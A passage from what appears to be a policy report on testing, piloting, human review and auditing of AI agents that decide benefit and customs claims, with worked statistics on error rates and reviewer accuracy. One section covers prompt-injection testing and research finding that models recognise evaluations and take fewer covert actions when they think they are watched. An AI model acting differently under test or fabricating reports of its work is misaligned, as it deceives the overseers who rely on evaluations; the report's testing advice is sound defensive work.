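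Paired tests miss errors that affect both applicants in a pair equally. In Brazil, women who gave the same answer to the maternity question got the same decision whatever their names, but the question still led to refusals for many who were probably entitled.

### Attacks, and models that recognise a test

People who did not build the system should try to break it with injected instructions, forged payslips and repeated attempts. They should attack the whole system, including the registers and the letter templates, because an injected instruction that fails against the model alone may work once the agent has tools.

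Britain has published unusually detailed test results for GOV.UK Chat, a government assistant that answers questions about public services but does not decide cases. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Reviewers checked over 1,000 questions and answers by hand, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% and that all 508 attempts to provoke a harmful answer failed. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that AISI and Anthropic had helped with the safeguards and the test attacks.

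By the rule above, 508 failures mean that such attacks succeed less than about 0.6% of the time. This estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tried, and real attackers will change their methods when their first attempts fail.

The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* notes that many of the remaining answers were partly correct, and that an answer can state a general rule but omit the exception that applies to the person asking. That omission may be harmless in a chatbot's answer, but an agent that ignored the exception would refuse the claim. Before the launch, a minister called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context". To support that comparison, the service would have to ask call-centre staff the same questions and mark both sets of answers the same way.

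No one seems to have published a comparable test of an agent that decides benefit claims or customs declarations. Nevada officials say they ran "dozens of tests" on transcripts of appeal hearings before signing a contract with Google for a tool that recommends decisions. Even if 36 such tests had produced no errors, the true error rate could have been as high as 8%.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people were more accurate on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

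An agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated, and more when the researchers reduced that awareness. Because this evidence comes from tests for misconduct, it probably has little bearing on whether an agent multiplies correctly by 2.15, but more on whether it would report a phone call to an employer that it never made. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by avoiding placeholder names and suspiciously round sums, but real files are more convincing than invented ones.

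### Shadow running, and who is right when staff disagree

In shadow running, the agent receives each new case at the same time as staff, and its decision goes into a log that they can't see. If they could see it, automation bias would lead them to agree with the agent too often. The shadow period should include the busy season and at least one change of benefit rates.

When the two decisions differ, the agency should not assume that the official was right. A reviewer should get the file and both decisions without knowing which is the agent's. The reviewer may find that either one is wrong, that both are, or that the law allows both. The agency also has to review a random sample of the cases in which agent and official agreed, since they can make the same mistake. Suppose that 2,000 cases in shadow produce this:

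- They disagree in 160 cases. Reviewers find the agent wrong in 60 and the official wrong in 80, and consider both decisions defensible in 20.
- They agree in 1,840 cases. Reviewers check 300 of these and find three in which both were wrong, which suggests about 18 in total.

The agent then made about 78 mistakes (3.9%) and the officials about 98 (4.9%). An agency that treated its officials' decisions as correct would have counted 160 mistakes by the agent (8%) and none by the officials. It might have rejected the agent, even though it made fewer mistakes, or retrained it to copy the officials' errors. The officials' mistakes also affected real people, so the agency must correct those it has found and look for the rest.

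Shadow running is limited because the agent can't write to the claimant. If an official asks for a missing payslip and the agent later reads it in the file, the agent gets credit for a case that the official completed. Testers should give the agent the file as it first arrived and record what it would have asked for.

### Pass marks, and the American rules for going live

The agency should set its pass marks before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieved. It should set the highest acceptable rates of wrongful refusal and wrongful award, overall and for each group, and decide how consistent repeated runs must be. It should also list the failures, such as inventing evidence, that will stop the launch if they happen even once, whatever the averages are.

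If the agent fails, the developers need new cases for the next attempt, because otherwise they could fix its errors on the old cases and little else. Even with new cases, an agent whose true rate of wrongful refusal is exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the 600-refusal test by luck, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The agency should therefore also limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample each time.

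US rules already require much of this for the computer systems that states use in SNAP. eCFR's *State Systems Advance Planning Document (APD) process* makes continued federal funding conditional on tests. Before testing starts, the state must submit a plan that sets out the results the system has to achieve and the roles of the people who will confirm them. The state then needs federal agreement to begin a live pilot, which usually lasts at least three months, and again to extend the system statewide.

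The Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS SNAP Eligibility System Go Live Requirements* (2023) sets out the detailed criteria, including a plan for returning to the old system, with named decision-makers, and evidence that no household gets paid twice. Its 95% accuracy requirement applies to management reports, such as the count of overdue applications. For benefit decisions, payment accuracy in the pilot area has to be "statistically comparable" to what it was before. This standard is weak when samples are small. If a month's sample contains 50 refusals and no errors, the true rate of wrongful refusal could still be 6%.

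Shadow running does not count as the pilot. In *Requirement to Conduct Live Pilot Test in SNAP System Implementations* (2016), the Food and Nutrition Service rejected "parallel processing", in which staff enter each case in both systems and compare the results, because the old system still supplies the data for payments. It also rejected pilots that cover only some of an area's cases. The service was writing about ordinary software, with civil servants making the decisions. When an agent decides alone, a pilot with the full caseload exposes every claimant in the area to any undiscovered fault. Shadow running should therefore come first, and enough staff should stay on to take the work back.

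### Cost and expertise

When the Food and Nutrition Service proposed these testing rules, six of the comments it received objected to the extra work, delay and cost. The service replied that Congress wanted closer scrutiny of new systems. The staff time needed per claim depends mostly on the size of the office. If two officials each spend half an hour on every one of 2,000 test cases, the work takes 2,000 hours. That is 72 seconds per claim for an office with 100,000 claims a year and 24 minutes per claim for one with 5,000.

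Ho and colleagues address the objection that an agency has a reason to keep a bad manual system if it must test AI but never its staff. They propose matching the testing effort to the stakes, allowing small pilots with safeguards, and letting agencies that have no figures on staff performance collect them during the pilot. They still want the most demanding tests, including field experiments, for systems that decide claims by themselves.

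Lack of expertise may be the harder problem. The lawyer who challenged Arkansas's care algorithm told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*). Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the federal department that oversees SNAP no longer thinks human oversight of AI is sustainable after staff cuts.

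Agencies can share some of the work of testing. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* criticizes agencies for running separate evaluations whose results can't be compared. CMS recommends that states share test cases for Medicaid, and this could also work for SNAP, whose core rules are federal. States should keep some test cases secret, because a supplier that has seen a case can prepare its agent for it.

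### Testing again when the law changes

When the law is amended, the agency should correct the expected answers, then run the same cases through the old and new versions of the system. Lawyers should be able to trace each changed outcome to the amendment, and every case the amendment was meant to affect should have changed. That second check would have exposed Australia's automatic cancellations, which continued after "must" became "may" in the law. The test set also needs cases on both sides of the date the new rule starts. The agency should run the same comparison when a supplier updates the model, but in that case the correct answers stay the same.

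Wisconsin used a statistical model trained on past unemployment claims to either lift the hold on a claim or leave the claim for staff to decide. The state tested the model only during the design phase, by comparing its predictions with what staff had decided, so any mistakes by staff counted as correct answers. State auditors later found that the projected weekly error rate had ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over six months, and criticised the lack of continued checks on accuracy. The agency replied that it needed to retrain the model only after significant changes, for example in the law, but the auditors had asked for continued testing, which doesn't require retraining.

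## Limits on the agent's authority and review by staff

Wisconsin's model could release an unemployment claim from a hold, but only a person could refuse one. This limited the harm from weak testing, though a wrong prediction could still delay a claim or lead to payment of one that staff would have refused. An agency can limit an AI agent in a similar way before launch by deciding which records the agent may open and change, how much it may pay, which cases go to an official and how many offices use it at first.

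### Databases, payments and referrals

An agent reaches registers and payment systems through accounts, and each account has its own permissions. For the mother of two who applies for SNAP, they might look like this:

| System | The agent may | Only an official may |
|---|---|---|
| Wage and benefit registers | Read entries for the household | Look up anyone else |
| Case file | Add a fact and its source | Delete or overwrite a fact |
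| Payment system | Start an award up to a ceiling | Exceed the ceiling or change the bank account |
| Letters | Ask for evidence, announce an award | Refuse, cut or stop the benefit |

The registers and the payment system have to enforce the limits on the agent's authority, because the agent may fail to follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. For example, the agency can give the agent a key that opens only the records of the household in the current case and expires when the case closes. The agency also has to control who can add people to a household, because otherwise the agent could open a stranger's wage record by listing the stranger as a member.

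A ceiling on each payment catches absurd amounts but misses many faults. Suppose an office makes 1,000 awards a day, averaging 300 dollars, and a fault doubles them all. A ceiling of 1,000 dollars per award would stop few of them, since the average doubled award is 600 dollars. A ceiling of 360,000 dollars on the day's total, 20% above normal, would stop the agent after 600 awards, when it had overpaid 180,000 dollars. Without the daily ceiling, it would overpay 300,000 dollars that day and again the next.

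Ceilings can also hurt people who have already waited a long time, because arrears make their first payment large. The agent should pay such a claimant up to the ceiling at once and refer the rest to an official. In customs, the authority can cap the duty at stake in an automatic release and list goods, such as batteries, that the agent may not release at all.

Some cases should go to an official whatever the amount, such as those with contradictory evidence or a suspected injected instruction. The agency can find other doubtful cases by having the agent decide every claim twice and sending it to an official if the two decisions differ. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested language models on deciding which homeless households should get help first, and found that two runs of the same model could rank the same households very differently. Comparing two runs won't catch mistakes that the agent makes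 every time.

### From one office to all

Results from the first office to try a tool tend to make it look better than it is. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight unemployment adjudicators in Colorado a language model that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers. The adjudicators worked on old claims, using the model in some weeks but not in others. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could be chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know how each draft was written saw no clear overall difference in quality.

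The adjudicators also did better than usual without the model. In 56% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, and in 26% they preferred the originals. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time or taken more care because they were in a trial. An agency that had compared the model only with its old files would have credited the software with an improvement that people achieved without it. Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing such systems gradually instead of making a single decision about whether to deploy them.

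A small pilot is also likely to miss rare kinds of cases. Suppose a three-month pilot runs in one office that handles 500 claims in that time, and one claim in 5,000 involves a child who applies through a guardian. The pilot has about a 10% chance of including at least one such claim. A pilot in ten such offices would have a 63% chance. The agency should therefore expand from one office to ten before expanding to fifty, and include offices with different kinds of claimants, such as seasonal workers.

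If the agency randomly chooses the order in which offices start using the agent, the offices still waiting provide a fair comparison. The agency should also avoid giving the agent new powers in the same month that it adds offices, because if refusals then rose, nobody could tell which change caused the rise.

### Software grants, people refuse

In Canada's visitor visa system, software may grant an application but only a person may refuse one. The immigration department, IRCC, began using the system in 2018 for applications from China and India and later extended it to all applications from abroad (IRCC 2022).

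After the software approves an applicant's eligibility for one of these visas, an officer assesses admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records, and decides whether to issue the visa. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, none of the department's systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software also gives final approval to some applications: the electronic travel authorization for visitors who don't need a visa, and a temporary measure for people fleeing Ukraine. Both use only rules that officers wrote, while the visitor visa system also uses patterns from data analysis.

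Officers may wrongly read the absence of an automatic approval as advice to refuse, and IRCC trains them not to. IRCC also has a tool that looks for risk patterns in past fraud cases, but does not pass the results directly to the officers who decide individual applications.

Immigration lawyers doubt that these precautions are enough. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that once the system flags a file as high-risk, officers look for reasons to refuse it. She has seen risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases, so it is hard to tell from the refusal files she has reviewed how often this happens. IRCC maintains that its tools do not make or alter decisions. New Canadian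 Media found no independent review of whether the triage produces uneven results for different groups.

Delays can also harm applicants, even if the software never refuses anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's impact assessment with thousands of online posts by applicants. The assessment rates the harm as at most moderate and reversible, while applicants described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, according to New Canadian Media.

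In Texas, a rule-based bot described in a 2025 memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service sends adverse notices, without staff review, to people who live alone and appear in death records. A wrong match can leave a living person without money for food, although a correct one harms nobody and death ends entitlement without any need for judgement. If the bot sent 10,000 of these notices a year, or about 40 per working day, one official spending five minutes on each could check them all in three hours and twenty minutes a day. Saving so little staff time does not justify sending the notices unchecked.

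### What the asymmetric rule costs

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 800 of them are entitled to it. The agent immediately grants 710 claims, including 10 from people who are not entitled, and sends the other 290 to staff. Of those 290 claimants, 100 are entitled and 190 are not.

The direct cost of the 10 wrongful awards, at 300 dollars each, is 3,000 dollars a month. Some would have happened anyway. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), which simulates SNAP reviews, assumes that AI cannot detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the file is unlikely to contain any sign of it. An official who reads only the same file would miss it too. But applicants may learn which answers bring automatic approval, and then the number of wrongful awards will grow.

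The rule also raises the share of claims reaching officials that come from people who are not entitled, from 20% to 66%. An official who refused every claim in the queue would be right about two times out of three, but would wrongly refuse 100 people. To keep officials from refusing claims out of habit, the agency can add unmarked copies of claims that the agent has already granted. This doesn't delay anyone's payment, but officials spend time on claims that are already settled.

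American states have a financial reason to prefer wrongful refusals. From October 2027, a state with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. As Chohlas-Wood explains, auditors calculate this rate from a sample of households that receive benefits. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals, because refused households are not in the sample. A state can therefore lower its error rate by refusing doubtful claims, even though this treats claimants worse.

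The rule must also cover the amount awarded. If an agent awards 200 dollars to someone entitled to 300, it has refused a third of the benefit, even though the letter looks like an approval. An official should confirm any award lower than the claimant's own figures would produce.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Requiring a person to review every refusal is worthwhile only if that person finds the agent's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that people mostly can't do the oversight that policies require of them, and that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Experiments support much of his first argument, though automation bias is only part of the reason people miss mistakes.

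In two experiments on public decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

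Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that Dutch police officers using a mock system for predicting crime followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and that explanations did not increase their trust. Officers like these could reject a recommendation that seems wrong to them, but are unlikely to reject one that confirms a prejudice.

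The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some got no advice, some got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

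The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without advice they slightly favoured women, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still changed the outcome, and human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

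*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with benefit staff and a language model. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers scored 76%. That was 27 percentage points above the control group, but they would have scored about 20 points higher still if they had accepted every suggestion.

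On easy questions, wrong suggestions from the chatbot cut caseworkers' share of correct answers from 75% to 30%, which means many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right alone. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation of 0.04).

These results allow a rough estimate of what such a reviewer adds. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had both right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers answered correctly 73% of the time after a right suggestion and 19% after a wrong one. If a chatbot is right on 90% of such questions, the caseworkers' accuracy is:

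0.90 × 73% + 0.10 × 19% ≈ 68%

The caseworkers would correct about a fifth of the chatbot's mistakes, but they would also change so many right answers to wrong ones that the result would be worse than the chatbot alone. They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, had no manual, and have less training than the officials who decide SNAP claims. A real review should therefore go better, but an agency can't assume it will. In-Mind's research overview, *Human oversight of AI*, also concludes that people and AI together rarely do better than AI alone.

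In the Colorado trial, however, two adjudicators said the model often helped them find new topics to ask about. Magesh and colleagues report that reviewers strongly preferred these two adjudicators' drafts when they had used the model, and that the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. The model helped weaker staff most, but this result is based on only two people. Staff may also have contributed to the lower error rate among the Michigan fraud findings in which they were involved.

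Reviewers also do better when they know what to check. Chohlas-Wood cites a state that projected it would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter if experienced caseworkers checked selected SNAP cases before payment. This is a forecast about checks on human decisions, but the reviewers had a specific task, such as comparing the recorded income with the evidence.

### The load of 10,000 refusals a day

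Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 refusals a day and an official spends five minutes on each. That makes 50,000 minutes, or 833 hours. With seven working hours a day, the agency needs about 120 reviewers. The number depends heavily on how thorough the review is:

| Minutes per refusal | What an official can do | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read a summary | 48 |
| 5 | Check income against the evidence | 120 |
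| 7.5 | Check several parts of the claim | 179 |
| 30 | Decide the claim afresh | 715 |

The times of 5 and 7.5 minutes come from the state that Chohlas-Wood cites. Its caseworkers took slightly less than five minutes to check income alone. None of the numbers includes leave or illness. If each reviewer works 44 weeks a year, the number of reviewers needed rises from 120 to about 141.

Brazil's social security institute (INSS) automatically refused 280,231 claims in the first half of 2025, or about 2,240 per working day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 27 people. That is a modest number for a national institute, especially given that its own auditors found that 42% of the refusals they sampled conflicted with the claimant's documents or official records.

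Whether review is worthwhile depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If 2% of the 10,000 refusals proposed each day are wrong and reviewers find half of these, they prevent 100 wrongful refusals a day and spend a little over eight hours of review time for each one prevented. That time seems well spent if the claimant would otherwise lose a year's income. But if the reviewers also overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct refusals, they create 98 wrongful awards a day.

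A second AI system could point reviewers to the likely error. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewing cases by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. Much of this advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are right, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors, so they fix about 7.7 errors an hour. Without flags, it assumes that checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so reviewers would fix only three errors an hour even if every part they checked contained one. The advantage holds across a wide range of other assumptions, but no one has shown that a real system flags SNAP errors this well. The simulation covers only households that received benefits, so it doesn't show whether flags would find wrongful refusals.

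### What makes a review real

The first condition is that reviewers have enough time, which the agency should set by measuring how long a careful check takes. If 60 reviewers must check 10,000 refusals a day, they have only about two and a half minutes for each. If a careful check takes longer, the agency should have the agent propose fewer refusals, for example by asking for missing evidence before proposing one.

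Reviewers also need the power to overrule the agent, and overruling should take no more effort than agreeing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written report to a supervisor, tired officials will tend to agree. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they never learned whether decisions had been right. An agency can tell reviewers in writing what justifies overruling a refusal, and later show them how their cases ended.

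The official should see the evidence before the agent's recommendation. If the refusal depends on income, the screen can first show the payslips, have the official enter the pay frequency and monthly amount, and then show the agent's figures. Gosciak and colleagues did not test this order, but so many caseworkers in their study abandoned answers they would have got right alone that the extra time is justified. Officials need to follow this order only for the fact that decides the case.

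The agency can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in their files. At five minutes per file, a reviewer sees 84 refusals a day, and if 2% are wrong, fewer than two need correcting. The agency can add two files with known mistakes to each reviewer's daily files, such as one with a twice-monthly payslip recorded as two-weekly. After 20 working days, each reviewer has seen 40 planted files. A reviewer who found 20 of the mistakes probably catches between 35% and 65% of such errors. This range is too wide for ranking individuals, but the combined result for 120 reviewers is reliable. The software must remove the planted files before any letters go out.

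The agency should publish how often reviewers overrule the agent and what share of planted errors they find. An overrule rate of 1% is hard to interpret alone because the agent could be very accurate or the reviewers could be inattentive. If the same reviewers find half of the planted errors, and those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, the agent is probably wrong in about 2% of its proposed refusals. About half of the claimants affected by these errors would still receive a wrongful refusal signed by an official.

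## Monitoring decisions after launch

The agency has to keep measuring the whole system after launch, and for that it needs a good record of each decision. An official who reviews refusals one at a time can't see that one office now refuses twice as many claims as it did last month, and nobody reviews the awards an agent grants by itself. New faults can also appear when a supplier updates the model or benefit rates change.

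### What to record for each decision

The record should let someone who had no part in the case reconstruct it. For the mother of two whose two-weekly payslip the agent misread as twice-monthly, it would contain the following:

| Record | Contents in her case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The payslip as it arrived, and each register's reply with the date and time |
| Facts | "Paid twice a month", with the document and line the agent took this from |
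| Versions | The exact model, its instructions, the rules engine's code and the benefit rates |
| Tool calls | Every register query, calculation and letter, including those that failed |
| Outcome | The amount, the start date and any official who confirmed it |
| Notice | The text she received, and when and how the agency sent it |

The agency has to keep the data the register returned as well as the query, because an employer may correct the wage entry a month later. It also has to record the exact model version, since a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Even the same version of a language model may produce a different output when the case is rerun, so the agency has to keep the original output too.

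The USDA Food and Nutrition Service asks states in a memo to plan for auditing their AI, but the memo does not specify what a log must contain.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is worth keeping as a clue, but like the explanation in a notice, it is not a reliable record of why the model made its decision. Auditors can check a stated reason by running the case again with only the cited fact changed and comparing the two decisions.

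### Warning signs

The refusal rate is the easiest signal to watch, but it varies by chance. Suppose an office decides 500 claims a week and normally refuses 20% of them. The standard deviation of its weekly rate is about 1.8 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a rate of 23% in one week. If the alarm were set three standard deviations above the normal rate, at 25.4%, an agency with 50 such offices would get about five false alarms a year. At two standard deviations it would get more than one a week, and staff would soon ignore them. The agency should also track the rate for each group of claimants. It should compare each office with its own past, because a fault in a shared model can raise refusals everywhere at once, and comparing offices with each other could miss this.

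Tracking enrolment can reveal losses that refusal rates miss, such as households that drop out at renewal. Amanda Renteria, head of the civic technology organisation Code for America, told Axios that a sharp drop in eligibility could mean an AI system needs correcting. A new law or a better job market can also reduce enrolment, so a drop justifies reviewing cases but does not prove a fault.

Overturned decisions are stronger evidence of error, but they come months late and only when people appeal. Brazil's pension software refused some claimants who then got their benefit by applying again, and a count of successful appeals would have missed them. The agency should also count people who reapply within a few weeks or call repeatedly about the same decision.

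Test cases with known answers can reveal a change in the system's decisions within a day. If the agency feeds 50 of them into the live system each morning, and a model update breaks 5% of cases like these, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The payment system has to recognise the test cases and block any money or letters. Test cases can only detect the kinds of fault that the people who wrote them thought to include.

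Federal rules already require American states to collect some of these figures. Under eCFR's *Major changes in program design*, a state that relies substantially more on automation in SNAP must report 17 monthly measures, including refusals, late approvals and households that miss the renewal deadline. It must report them separately for households with elderly or disabled members and break many of them down by area. The state must also separate households it found ineligible from those whose eligibility it could not determine. A rise in the second group suggests that an agent is failing to obtain evidence.

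The state sends these figures only once a quarter and normally stops a year after the change is fully in place, although a supplier may update the model after that. A change in automation is exempt if the state documents that it should affect less than 5% of applicants or participants. In *A Review of Major Changes in Program Design and Management Evaluation Systems* (2026), the USDA Food and Nutrition Service notes a rise in reported changes involving bots and staff outside the merit system. It expects 33 qualifying changes of all kinds a year, which would produce 132 quarterly reports. In the notice, the service does not say whether the public will be able to read them.

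### Why some audits must be random

In a random audit, people fully re-examine cases drawn by chance, including cases that nobody flagged. Without one, an agency can't know how many errors its other checks miss. Suppose an AI agent decides 100,000 claims and software flags 5,000 as doubtful. Staff check those and find 1,000 errors. If 2% of the other 95,000 decisions are also wrong, the agency has missed 1,900 errors and found only about a third of the total. Auditing 500 of the unflagged cases at random would turn up about ten errors and reveal the problem.

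Checking only suspicious cases can also make the flagging software worse. The software learns from the cases staff check, so it gets better at recognising errors they already know about but learns nothing about others. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper on insurance claims, shows that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, so that even low-scoring claims might be checked.

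Customs data show how much this can matter. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import declarations from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports, so the researchers knew which were fraudulent. They simulated each country gradually cutting inspections to 10% and letting a model choose the goods. Each week the model learned only from the goods it had selected. In a second version, officers chose a tenth of the inspections at random.

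*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country, used a different model and varied the random share from 0% to 100%. The revenue figures in the table come from the first study and show the extra duty collected as a percentage of the most that the same number of inspections could have collected.

| Country | Declarations | Fraudulent | Revenue, targeted only | Revenue, a tenth random | Best random share in the second study |
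|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | None |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | None |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 10% |
| C | 1.90 million | 1.7% | – | – | 20% |

In country T, targeting alone failed because trade changed. For one group of goods, for example, the main source country changed in 2017. The model kept selecting the kinds of shipments it had already learned to flag, and its performance did not recover even as its training data grew. Mai and colleagues found that in the last two years of the data, targeting alone collected 9.0% of the achievable revenue, slightly less than the 9.7% collected by choosing every inspection at random.

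The weakness of targeting alone was clearest with new importers. In country T, it collected 1.1% of the achievable revenue on their goods, compared with 13.2% for a method that adjusts the share of random inspections as trade and the model's performance change.

The two studies disagree about countries M and N, where trade was more stable. The first found that random inspections brought a tiny gain, and the second that they brought a loss. In country M, the adjustable method collected 56% of the achievable revenue, compared with 62% for targeting alone. The disagreement may be due to the studies' different models or to the second study's lower inspection rate in M (2%). In country C, targeting alone worked best until 2018 and then fell behind. An authority can't know in advance when its trade will change, so a random share of about a tenth seems a reasonable precaution.

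These simulations use past data, so traders could not react to the new inspection policy. They measure revenue, not safety, and the models predate today's AI agents. But the problem comes from learning only from selected cases, so a more capable model that learns this way would have it too. Slides that South Korea's customs service presented to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, list random selection alongside coded rules and AI as ways to choose shipments. Random selection should reduce the risk that the service's daily retraining entrenches old mistakes.

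### How many decisions to audit

Suppose an agent made mistakes in 3% of cases when it launched, and the agency wants to know if this rises to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. In the normal distribution, these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.84, and the number of cases to audit is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)]² ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 540

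Among 540 cases, the auditors should find about 16 errors if the rate is still 3% and 27 if it has risen to 5%. The agency can set its alarm at 23. Because errors come in whole numbers, this gives a false alarm about 6% of the time and misses a real rise about 19% of the time. Smaller changes need much larger samples:

| Rise in the error rate | Cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | 260 |
| 3% to 5% | 540 |
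| 3% to 4% | 1,990 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 |

The 540 cases must all be of the kind the agency wants to measure. If the agent proposes to refuse a fifth of claims, a random sample of 540 contains only about 108 refusals, too few to detect the same rise among them. The agency should therefore sample refusals and awards separately. It should include refusals that officials have confirmed, because a wrong refusal harms the claimant whether the agent or the official made the mistake.

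PRIA's *USDA Updates SNAP Negative Case Review Form Schedule* gives a federal estimate of 3.15 hours per response for reviewing refused and ended SNAP cases. If auditing each decision takes that long, a sample of 540 takes about 1,700 hours, slightly more than one official's working year. For an office with 100,000 claims a year, a monthly audit of this size would occupy about 13 people. That is expensive, but a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5% would mean about 167 more wrong decisions every month. The office could audit monthly for the first year and after each major update, and quarterly at other times. An office with 5,000 claims a year would have to audit more than a month's claims each time, so small offices that use the same system should pool their samples.

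An audit also has to go beyond the file, for example with a call to the employer to settle the pay frequency.

### SNAP quality control as a precedent

SNAP has audited random cases for decades. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive the benefit, roughly a thousand a year in a large state. Reviewers who had no part in the original decision examine the file, interview the household and verify facts such as income with other sources. Federal reviewers then re-examine some of these cases, and the official error rate accounts for any differences between their findings and the state's, so a state can't lower its rate just by overlooking its own errors.

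The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, down from 10.93% a year earlier (USDA, 2026). The errors came to $10.1 billion. Only ten states had a rate below 6% (Nebraska DHHS, *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*). Research by the nonprofit U.S. Digital Response found that wage and salary data account for 43% of erroneous payments (Route Fifty, *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates*). An agent that reads payslips would therefore work on the part of the claim where errors are already most common.

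This system would miss some of an agent's mistakes. Reviewers do not count errors below a threshold, which was 57 dollars a month in 2025. The misread payslip led to an overpayment of 32.40 dollars, or 48.60 dollars with the housing deduction, so an agent could repeat that error in thousands of cases without changing the official rate. The results also appear slowly, as USDA did not publish the figures for October 2024 to September 2025 until June 2026. An agency that uses an AI agent should copy the sampling and the independent checks, but count smaller errors and review the results every month.

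A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households whose benefits a state refused, ended or suspended. It rose from 23% in 2016 to 44.5% in 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, but the rate also counts faulty notices. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. That figure is a better guide to wrongful refusals, although some of those households may have been ineligible for another reason.

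States differ widely on this measure. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* gives 2024 rates of 18.4% for Idaho and 82.3% for Georgia. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets targets of 6% for payment errors and 1% for errors in refusals and terminations, and reports the state's findings. An agency could publish the same figures for its AI agent, separately from those for its staff.

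### Do penalties for payment errors encourage wrongful refusals?

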